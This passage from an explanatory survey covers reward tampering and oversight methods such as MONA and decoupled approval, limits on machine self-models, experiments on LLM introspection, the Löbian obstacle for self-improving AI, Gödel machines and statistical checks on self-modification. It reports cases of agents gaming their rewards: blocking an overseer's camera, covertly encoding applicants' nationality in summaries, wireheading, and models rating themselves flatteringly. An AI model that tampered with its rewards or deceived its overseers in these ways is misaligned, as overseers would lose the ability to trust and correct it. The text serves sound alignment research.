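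The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent considered. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised a single step pushed one box into the hole as intended, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, a range of horizons gave good performance without tampering. In a real task, a designer who doesn't already know how the tampering works would have trouble finding that range. The approval in this experiment also came from a policy that already solved the task honestly, which is more help than most overseers could give.

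How much performance a MONA agent loses depends on what the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval matches the future reward that an expert would earn from each position, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. But it will miss good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Their example is the 37th move in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which MONA would probably never have learned because top players took it for a blunder until the game was over.

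MONA gives up some reward that nobody wanted the agent to earn. In another test, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones, then inferred nationality from the tone. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

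The cheating returned when the researchers based approval on results. They let a frozen copy of the model finish each decision and used its score as the approval, and the summaries soon began to encode nationality again. Approval therefore has to be based on the overseer's expectations rather than on results. This is awkward because people usually discover that their expectations were wrong by looking at results.

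MONA doesn't stop an agent from tampering in a single step or trying to mislead the overseer about the current step. The REALab agents that sought approval without decoupling were nearly MONA agents, and they grabbed any block within reach. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to judge, though they admit nobody knows how small that would be for a superhuman agent. They thought the systems of early 2025 probably didn't need the method and offered it as preparation for more capable ones.

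### Back to the thermometers

MONA fails most clearly on Tyler's thermometers when the readings still count as immediate reward and the liquid nitrogen is within reach, because the machine can chill a thermometer and collect the reward in a single step. MONA does better if the machine would first have to order the nitrogen, because it gets no reward for the order unless the overseer sees a good use for the nitrogen. The designer could also drop the readings and reward only approval. A competent overseer would then give the machine no reason to chill anything.

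Decoupled approval handles a single step. Chilling the thermometers may inflate the next rating, but that rating is for some other action. The method fails if the false readings persuade the supervisor that chilling the thermometers cooled the planet, because this raises the rating of that specific action.

Hibbard's agent leaves the thermometers alone if its utility function refers to the planet's temperature in its model, but chills them if the function refers to the readings. Value reinforcement learning tolerates a little more error in specifying the goal. Chilling the thermometers makes a high reward certain, but an agent that gives even a 1% probability to the goal "cool the planet" predicts that an accurate sensor might report a low one. The constraint forbids the action because these predictions don't match. But real agents will have to accept approximate matches, and a tolerance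 above 1% would allow the action again. Everitt and Hutter list the effect of such approximations as an open question.

Both methods that aim at the world therefore need a designer to distinguish the planet from the thermometer readings, since ordinary experience won't make that distinction for them. Decoupled approval and MONA rely on a supervisor to make it, who has to know that a cold thermometer is no use if the planet is still warm. That seems easy here, but a capable machine would propose actions whose effects on the climate are much harder to judge. If the supervisor knows about the climate only from the same thermometers, neither method can supply the missing information, and extra evaluators would help only if some of them had another source.

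## Can a machine hold a complete model of itself?

A machine that judges changes to itself by their effects has to predict what its changed self will do, so it needs a *self-model*, an internal description of its own program, state or behaviour. Everitt and colleagues assumed that their realistic chess agent had a perfect one. Whether a real machine could have one depends on what the model has to contain. A machine can easily hold a copy of its own program, but a record of its complete current state doesn't fit inside it, and no general method predicts its future behaviour.

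### A program that contains its own text

An old argument holds that a machine cannot contain even a complete copy of itself, because a complete model of the machine must include the model, which must include a model of the model, and so on without end. A perfectly detailed map of England laid out on English ground would have the same problem, since it would have to show itself.

Programmers refute this with a *quine*, a program that takes no input and prints its own text. Here is one in English:

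> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quotation. There is no regress because the reader prints the quoted words twice, once plainly and once in quotation marks, so the text doesn't need a further quotation to describe the first.

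Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* of 1938 extends the trick to every kind of calculation. Let *T* be any procedure that takes the text of a program and an input. Kleene proved that there is a program *e* that does to every input *x* what *T* does when given *e*'s own text and *x*:

*e*(*x*) = *T*(*e*, *x*)

If *T* prints the text it receives, *e* is a quine. If *T* searches the text for errors, *e* searches itself for errors. The construction takes three steps:

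1. For any program *q*, let *D*(*q*) be the text of a program that takes an input *x* and runs *q* on the pair (*q*, *x*).
2. Let *p* be the program that, given a pair (*q*, *x*), writes out the text *D*(*q*) and applies *T* to that text and *x*.
3. Let *e* be *D*(*p*). Running *e* on *x* runs *p* on (*p*, *x*), which applies *T* to *D*(*p*) and *x*. But *D*(*p*) is *e*.

In practice a program can usually open the file that contains it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did when they edited their own code. But a program can have a copy of itself without understanding it. Salib's paper-clip AI, for example, could copy all its parameters and still not know which of them held its goals.

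### Running out of room

A running machine also has a state, which is everything in its memory at a given moment. A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states. Suppose the machine sets aside *m* of those bits for a record of its whole state and uses the rest for other work. There are only 2ᵐ possible records, so on average 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ states share each one. With 10 bits of memory and an 8-bit record, 1,024 states share 256 records, an average of four per record.

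Compression can't fix this in general, because the same count applies to any code. It does help in special cases, such as a memory full of zeros, which has a short and exact description. If the record takes up all *n* bits, the state is trivially a record of itself, but the machine has no room left for anything to read it.

A quine avoids the problem because its author chose a text that is easy to reconstruct, and because it prints the copy somewhere else. A machine can similarly save a snapshot of its memory to a separate disk. But if the disk counts as part of the machine, the snapshot must record the disk's contents too, and it is out of date by the time the machine reads it.

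Thomas Breuer proved a version of this for physical observers in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995). No observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) gives the central step. If two states of the whole system leave the observer in exactly the same condition, the observer can't tell them apart, so its condition doesn't always determine the state of the whole system.

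Breuer's result allows an observer to distinguish many of the states, which is enough for most purposes. A chess machine considering an edit needs to know its goal and how it chooses moves, but not the value of every bit in its memory.

### The contrary program

Prediction fails for a different reason, which has nothing to do with memory. Suppose somebody writes a program called Predict, which takes the text of any program and always answers correctly, after a finite time, whether that program will print "yes". Now write a second program, Contrary, as follows:

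1. Contrary obtains its own text, which the recursion theorem allows.
2. It runs Predict on that text.
3. If Predict answers that Contrary will print "yes", Contrary prints "no". Otherwise it prints "yes".

Any answer Predict gives about Contrary is wrong, so Predict cannot exist. Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*. Alan Turing used one in the 1930s to show that the *halting problem* is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof above also works for halting if Contrary runs forever when the predictor returns "stops" and stops when the predictor returns "runs forever".

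In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack (*Rice's theorem*). Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will never issue a command to overwrite the reward counter. A program could then run the checker on its own text, overwrite the counter if it passed, and leave the counter alone if it failed. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no checker can correctly sort all programs into those that tamper and those that don't.

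These theorems assume unlimited memory. A real machine with *n* bits and no outside input must halt or return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, and if it returns to an earlier state, it repeats forever. A bigger machine could therefore in principle watch it long enough to determine whether it halts. For 300 bits that could take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, so the method has no practical value.

Time limits prediction even for programs that are certain to stop. Suppose a predictor could work out what any program will have printed after *t* steps in only *t*/2 steps. Contrary could run the predictor on itself, get the answer after *t*/2 steps, and use the remaining steps to print something else. The same argument rules out any predictor that leaves Contrary enough time to reverse the answer. A method that works for all programs must therefore sometimes take about as long as the program it predicts.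 Individual programs may still have shortcuts. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to a million one by one takes about a million additions, but a formula gives the total in a few operations.

A machine that tries to predict itself by simulating itself in full has an even worse problem, because the regress really is infinite. The simulated machine starts by simulating itself, as does the machine inside that simulation, and so on, so none of them ever acts.

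Thinkers outside computer science have reached similar conclusions. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a machine governed by deterministic physics can't calculate all its own future states, partly because its information about itself is always out of date. Donald MacKay pointed out in 1960 that believing a forecast of one's own choice changes the brain that makes the choice, so a forecast that is right while secret may be wrong once the person believes it. David Wolpert proved in 2008 that any device for prediction or observation must fail on some questions about the universe it belongs to, whatever that universe's laws and however powerful the device.

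### How much self-knowledge is left

Contrary is an odd program, and a machine built to model itself has no reason to behave like it. An agent that always does what its predictor forecasts will make every forecast correct, but the forecast then determines what the agent does.

Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a short proof shows that a program that counts down from ten to zero will stop. The theorem only rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every program. A checker that may also answer "don't know" can be right whenever it does give a verdict. A self-improving machine could make only the edits that such a checker approves, though it would also reject some good ones. Its designers could also write its code in a style that makes the important properties easy to prove. Löb's theorem creates a separate difficulty for proofs about a successor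 that itself relies on proofs.

The argument against complete self-models doesn't rule out approximate or statistical ones. The chess agent can know that it wins about 80% of its games without predicting its moves. Yampolskiy is right to worry that nobody can perfectly predict the effects of a modification, but a machine may not need to. It needs to know whether the new version will keep the old goal, and whether that is provable or even predictable depends on how people built the machine.

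### Do human minds escape?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people aren't bound by limits of this kind and so can't be machines. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. The argument starts from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Let *F* be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove this sentence". If *F* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*, so *G* is true.

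Suppose a mathematician can prove exactly what some such system *F* can prove. *F* can't prove *G*, but the mathematician, having followed Gödel's reasoning, can see that *G* is true. So the mathematician isn't equivalent to *F*, and since the argument works for any *F*, no machine can match a mathematician.

The flaw is in the claim that the mathematician can see that *G* is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician must also know that *F* is consistent. But by hypothesis *F* captures the mathematician's own reasoning, so the argument assumes that people know their own reasoning is consistent. Hilary Putnam had made this objection in 1960, and it still seems decisive. Even a logician can be wrong about consistency, as Gottlob Frege was when he built a system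 of logic on axioms he thought evident. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

Penrose replied that he meant what mathematicians accept as unassailable after correcting their mistakes. That helps with careless errors, but it doesn't show that the corrected beliefs are consistent, or that mathematicians could recognise the system that produces them if they saw it written out. C. H. Whiteley offered Lucas the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. It would be strange to conclude from this that their minds differ in kind from his.

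### Can a language model predict its own answers?

Experiments can test how much an existing machine knows about itself. Researchers look for *privileged access*, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates with hunger, since people know whether they are hungry without watching how they behave. A language model's statement about itself may be accurate without such access. In one experiment, a model correctly reported its own *sampling temperature*, the setting that controls how random its text is. But when later researchers asked a model to write a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, because it was judging by the style of the text, as any reader could.

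A better test is whether a model can predict itself more accurately than an outsider with the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models on about 30,000 questions of the form "if you received this prompt, what would be the second character of your answer?" It trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested both on new kinds of prompt without letting either reason in writing beforehand. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More training examples didn't close the gap.

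When the researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further training, its predictions also changed, matching the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7% of the time. Nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about. That would explain why the models failed to predict anything about long answers, such as the main character of a story they would write. A model does a limited amount of calculation before each word, which may be enough to simulate one word but not a whole story. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they themselves would give way when a user challenged their answer. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

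*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also objects that two models with different training may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself, without either examining its own workings. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the same study found that models' judgements about grammar tracked their own internal probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

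Results from 2026 have mostly gone against privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the two-model comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on questions about what would have changed a model's answer, and the outsider did as well as the model itself. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), models were at most marginally better at predicting which considerations would decide their own forecasts than at predicting which would decide another model's. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that the average confidence of a group of models predicted one model's performance better than that model's own confidence did, in all but one case, where the two were nearly equal.

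In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the broadest test, with nine sets of behavioural evaluations and twelve model entries, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They measured how often each model did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and compared those rates with various predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked a model's behaviour perfectly across situations, and 0 would mean they didn't track it at all.

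| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves and shown the questions | 0.35 |
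| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seem to have a rough theory of how AI assistants behave and to apply it to themselves. Asking about "you" rather than a generic agent mainly made their answers more flattering. They put their own rates of harmful behaviours about 15 percentage points below the generic agent's. The frontier models described themselves no better than the smaller ones did.

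There may be an exception in two tests of whether agents keep to a policy, where models differed most from one another. On these tests, models shown the questions did about 0.20 better when asked about themselves than when asked about agents in general. But other models' answers about themselves did at least roughly as well on both tests, so self-knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training. This is a mild, practical example of MacKay's difficulty with forecasts.

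These results don't refute Binder and colleagues, because they trained their models for the task and asked mostly about very short answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Long and consequential behaviours matter most when a machine is deciding whether a new version would behave well, and the evidence of self-knowledge is weakest for those behaviours.

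### Noticing an injected thought

Predicting behaviour tests self-knowledge indirectly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested it more directly by changing the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models and asking whether they noticed. A model's *activations* are the numbers it calculates as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations while the model answered a prompt unrelated to that concept. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked the model whether it detected one.

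A trial counted as a success only if the model identified the concept and reported an injection before mentioning it. The required order stopped the model from inferring the injection from its own text. At the best injection strength and place in the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, they never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 more inclined to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement doesn't explain the result. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

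Another of his experiments comes closer to ordinary self-monitoring. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer, and the model described it as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model described the word as intended. The model seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal state.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that detecting an injection requires access to internal states, but doubt that it requires monitoring them. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large would pass the test. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injections from normal trials, roughly as Claude had, but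 they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had been manipulated. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes a related criticism, that models detect something is wrong but can't identify the injected concept. Neither criticism settles what happens in Claude, which outsiders can't test in this way, and Lindsey's successes did require the model to identify the right concept. His models could also copy out a sentence while naming an unrelated concept injected over it, so they weren't simply mistaking the injection for text. Still, a machine guarding its goals would get limited use from a detector that can't distinguish tampering with the machine from a strange message.

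In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of its internal activity a model can put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, they found the direction in the activations that on average makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They use the name *J-space* for what small combinations of these directions can express. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main subject, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

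That small part controls what the model reports. The researchers had the model think of something, such as a sport, and swapped that concept for another before it answered. They split the pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space, which makes up about 6% or 7% of its variation, and the rest. The new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the part inside the J-space, but in only 5% when they swapped the rest with a change of the same size. Even that smaller effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

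Models also use information that they don't put in the J-space. When Claude had to continue a passage in the past tense, it chose a suitable word, but the label "past" never appeared there. The label did appear when Claude was asked when the events took place.

The 10% figure is a measurement and doesn't follow from the counting argument, which would allow a much fuller record. It is uncertain because the method mostly finds concepts that fit into a single vocabulary item, and because a share of variation isn't the same as a share of information. But if it is roughly right, a model that judged a proposed edit by what it could report about itself would miss most of the activity the edit might change.

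## Can a machine prove that its improved successor is trustworthy?

A machine that can report little of its own activity can still have the full text of its program. Mathematicians often prove what a program will do from its text alone. Such a proof would help Salib's AI, which finds self-improvement risky because it can't tell what its successor will value. But logic limits what a machine can prove about a successor that also relies on proofs.

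### Gödel and Löb

A *formal system* consists of a precise language, some axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a program can check it. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement.

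Gödel's two *incompleteness theorems* of 1931 apply to any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Such a system can neither prove nor disprove some statements (the first theorem), and it can't prove its own consistency (the second).

Martin Löb proved a stronger result in 1955. Let *F* be a system of this kind, and write □*P* for the statement "*F* proves *P*". Then □*P* → *P* means "if *F* proves *P*, then *P* is true". The survey *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) calls this, asserted for every statement *P*, the *reflection principle*. *Löb's theorem* says that *F* proves □*P* → *P* only when it already proves *P*.

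The proof uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If *F* proves *X*, then *F* proves □*X*.
- (b) *F* proves □(*X* → *Y*) → (□*X* → □*Y*).
- (c) *F* proves □*X* → □□*X*.

It also uses a sentence *L* that amounts to "if I am provable, then *P*". The trick behind the quine makes it possible to write such a sentence, and *F* proves that *L* is equivalent to □*L* → *P*. Now suppose that *F* proves □*P* → *P*. Then *F* proves each of these lines:

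1. *L* → (□*L* → *P*), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(*L* → (□*L* → *P*)), from line 1 by (a).
3. □*L* → □(□*L* → *P*), from line 2 by (b).
4. □*L* → (□□*L* → □*P*), from line 3 by (b) again.
5. □*L* → □□*L*, by (c).
6. □*L* → □*P*, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □*L* → *P*, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. *L*, because line 7 is what *L* is equivalent to.
9. □*L*, from line 8 by (a).
10. *P*, from lines 7 and 9.

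Gödel's second theorem follows from taking *P* to be "0 = 1". Since *F* disproves 0 = 1, the statement □*P* → *P* amounts to "*F* does not prove 0 = 1", which means that *F* is consistent. If *F* proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

### A successor with the same axioms

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-improving machines in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a machine acts only after proving in *F* that the action is safe. The machine is considering handing control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *F*.

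The machine's successor will take an action *b* only if *F* proves "*b* is safe". To conclude from this that *b* is safe, the machine needs the implication "if *F* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe". By Löb's theorem, *F* proves this implication only for actions that it already proves safe. This problem, called the *Löbian obstacle*, means that the machine would have to find a safety proof for everything its successor might do, which defeats the purpose of building a faster one.

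*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, points out that delegating is harder than acting, because the machine has to endorse every conclusion its successor might reach rather than the single conclusion it would act on. It can't do this even for its own present reasoning, so the obstacle arises even when the successor is an exact copy.

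One simple workaround is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let *F*₀ be a basic system. Let *F*₁ be *F*₀ plus the axiom that whatever *F*₀ proves is true, and let *F*₂ be *F*₁ plus the axiom that whatever *F*₁ proves is true. A machine that reasons in *F*₂ can approve a successor that reasons in *F*₁, which can approve one that reasons in *F*₀. The third machine can't approve a successor in this way unless there is a still weaker system to use. Starting from *F*₁₀₀ would allow 100 handovers, but each successor would be able to prove less than its predecessor, even though it is meant to be an improvement. Adding more axioms doesn't solve the problem, because each enlarged system is again unable to verify itself without restriction, as *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) notes.

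### What the ways round cost

According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also built two endless chains of successors, in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

One remedy, *parametric polymorphism*, lets all generations use the same system *T*. It adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and the principle that if *T* proves a statement and κ is greater than 0, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. This avoids circularity because the principle has no effect when κ is 0, covers only the case κ = 0 when κ is 1, and so on upwards.

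Each handover reduces κ by one. Suppose a grandchild acts on proofs of "this is safe if κ > 0". Its parent can then prove only that the action is safe if κ > 1, and the original machine only that it is safe if κ > 2. A person reading the last proof can drop the condition, because the theorem holds for every κ and the reader can choose κ = 3. The machine can't do the same, because if *T* asserted that κ > 2, its own principle would give κ − 1 > 2, so κ > 3, then κ > 4, and so on, which no number satisfies. At least in this simple version, the machine therefore has to act on a proof of safety that depends on a condition it can never prove.

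Another remedy is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences that refer to themselves, because these logics contain every principle that Löb's proof needs. It offers two logics that avoid this, but any such logic has to restrict at least one harmless-looking principle, such as "whatever I have proved, I know that I have proved".

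A third approach is to replace truth with probability. Alfred Tarski had shown that a system of this kind can't define "true" for its own sentences, since it could then form the sentence "this sentence is not true". Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed something slightly weaker in 2013, a machine that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. Whenever a sentence's probability lies strictly between two fractions *a* and *b*, the machine must assign probability 1 to the statement that it does. They proved that a coherent assignment of this kind exists. The machine can identify its own probabilities with arbitrary precision, but not exactly, and this imprecision is enough to avoid the paradox.

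A related idea is to assign probability 1 to whatever a system proves. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) suggests that a system could consistently adopt this principle about itself, because probability 1 doesn't imply truth. But *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that a probability assignment tied to the standard meaning of arithmetic can't be defined in arithmetic, because it would provide the definition of truth that Tarski ruled out. This means no program could calculate it.

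*Logical induction* lets a machine's probabilities improve over time instead of requiring them to be right from the start. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the machine's probability for that sentence. A separate program, the *deductive process*, keeps publishing theorems. The machine is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. The paper reports that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process.

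Many good habits of reasoning follow from this condition. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle. Similarly, an inductor with no quick way to calculate a distant digit of π will eventually assign a probability of about 10% to that digit being a 7.

The inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016), a fuller account, gives an example. The inductor gives a sentence a probability of at least 95% on the assumption that it will later consider the sentence more than 95% likely, even if it now considers it improbable. It makes a sensible exception for paradoxes such as "on a certain future day, my probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". This sentence is false if the future probability is exactly 0.5, and the inductor treats it as false on that assumption. If it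 assumes only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5.

This is the most attractive form of self-trust available, but a self-modifying machine would need more. The guarantees hold in the long run, with no date by which any particular belief will be reliable. They cover trust in the probabilities that the same process will later assign, not trust in a successor with a different program. The inductor also learns from theorems supplied by a trusted source, and the results don't cover an inductor that could add its own theorems to that supply.

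*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, and a commenter on the forum post *seeking collaborators* similarly proposed keeping a fixed top level in the learning algorithm. A fixed proof-checker doesn't have to prove itself trustworthy, because people have already decided to trust it. The drawbacks are that the machine can't improve this part and that somebody has to prevent the machine from changing it.

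### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, takes the opposite approach and describes a machine that can rewrite all its software. It starts with a program for solving problems and a *proof searcher*, which run side by side. Its axioms describe its hardware, its starting software, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function *u*. The searcher tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

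*u*(switch to the rewrite now) > *u*(keep running the present program)

The machine then hands control to the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that a rewrite is "globally optimal" if the machine can prove it better than keeping the present program, because keeping the present program includes continuing to search. Suppose the machine would earn 10 if it never changed, and it has found a rewrite worth 12. If further searching would lead to a total of 15, keeping the present program is worth 15, so the machine should keep looking. A rewrite that passes this test is better than waiting for another, but it is optimal only relative to the machine's axioms, its utility function and the searcher it started with.

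The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but in general its conclusion requires them to be true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if arithmetic is consistent, adding the false axiom that it is inconsistent produces no contradiction. An axiom about the environment can likewise be false without contradicting the others, and it can lead the machine to prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

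The Löbian obstacle seems to apply here too. Schmidhuber thinks it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they justify are good, and the machine can't prove in general that its own axioms justify only good rewrites. It would need an argument specific to the case. Schmidhuber says that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to, which makes such a proof valuable but probably hard to find.

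Schmidhuber accepts that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements that it can't prove useful. On an extreme reading of Rice's theorem, it could prove only trivial improvements useful. He replies that the theorem concerns infinite classes of programs, whereas a machine with a limited lifetime deals with a limited number of events. Small changes may also be easy to justify. If the fridge is empty at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30, a machine could prove that it should leave now and plan the route later. This is a fair answer to the objection from Rice's theorem. But people adopt most improvements because they have tried them, so Schmidhuber goes too far when he says that humans can't do much either without a proof that a change is useful.

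Proof doesn't prevent wireheading either. In Schmidhuber's standard example, utility is the expected sum of future rewards, and the machine receives reward as an input. Like other reward maximisers, the machine gains by taking over that input if it can do so quickly enough. If its axioms describe the takeover correctly, it can prove with simple arithmetic that it should start immediately.

Schmidhuber describes a similar case, in which the best policy in "certain uninteresting environments" is to activate a pleasure centre forever, and the machine may delete its proof searcher because it no longer needs one. If the machine could reach its own reward input, almost any environment would be uninteresting in this sense. The machine may change its utility function only if the change is better according to the old one, but that rule preserves a goal of collecting reward as well as it preserves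 any other goal. Schmidhuber also allows utility to depend on the state of the environment, but the designer would then have the same difficulty distinguishing the planet from the thermometers as with Hibbard's agent.

### Testing instead of proving

Working systems improve themselves without proofs. The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) describes language models that revise their own answers, train on data they have generated and rewrite the code around them. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on coding tasks by keeping changes that tested well. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a machine can test its successor without endorsing everything the successor will prove.

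*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that even extensive testing isn't enough for a machine more capable than people. In one example, an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a crude radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed the test but would be useless away from those computers. Soares and Fallenstein want a formal account of why a system should work, in addition to tests. This is a reasonable demand for a machine that nobody could correct after a mistake, but no one has met it for a modern neural network.

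Ordinary testing is also often wrong. A *greedy* rule accepts any change that scores higher than the current version on a set of test questions. Some changes score higher by luck, and others because the same questions guided earlier changes. Even a real gain may not lead to further gains. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, found that an agent's benchmark score doesn't match its ability to produce better descendants.

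*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical certificate. The method keeps the chance of *ever* accepting a change that isn't an improvement within a chosen limit, such as 5%, by dividing that limit among successive attempts. One schedule gives attempt *k* a share of 5% ÷ [*k*(*k* + 1)], so the first three attempts get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%.

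This protection needs a lot of evidence. By Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 9,500 paired comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement of five percentage points on the first attempt. The tenth attempt would need about 14,700, and an improvement of one point would need 25 times as many. Other tests may need fewer comparisons, but screening with too few can be unreliable. In a simulation of 2,000 runs, each with 40 rounds of changes to a numerical program, a rule that relied on eight test tasks per change accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of runs.

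Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, try to lose fewer good changes by controlling a different quantity, the expected *share* of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. Their method, TRUST, treats each comparison as a bet on the new version, starting with a stake of 1 that grows when the new version does well and shrinks when it does badly. If the change is unacceptable, the stake shouldn't grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. TRUST sets the target higher or lower depending on how much of its error budget remains. A language model helps to divide the budget, but its bad advice can only make TRUST miss good changes, because the guarantee holds for any division made in advance.

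Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models whose surrounding code and prompts could change. On average, 45.59% of the changes that the greedy rule accepted made the agent worse, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST also reached higher final scores than the other statistical methods they tried. Its guarantee assumes that reusing test questions inflates scores by no more than a limit the designer chooses, and it doesn't cover losses smaller than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of one point, 20 accepted changes that each lowered the score by 0.9 points would lower it by 18 points in total without violating the guarantee. This didn't happen in the experiments, where TRUST's largest fall from an earlier peak averaged only 0.047 points.

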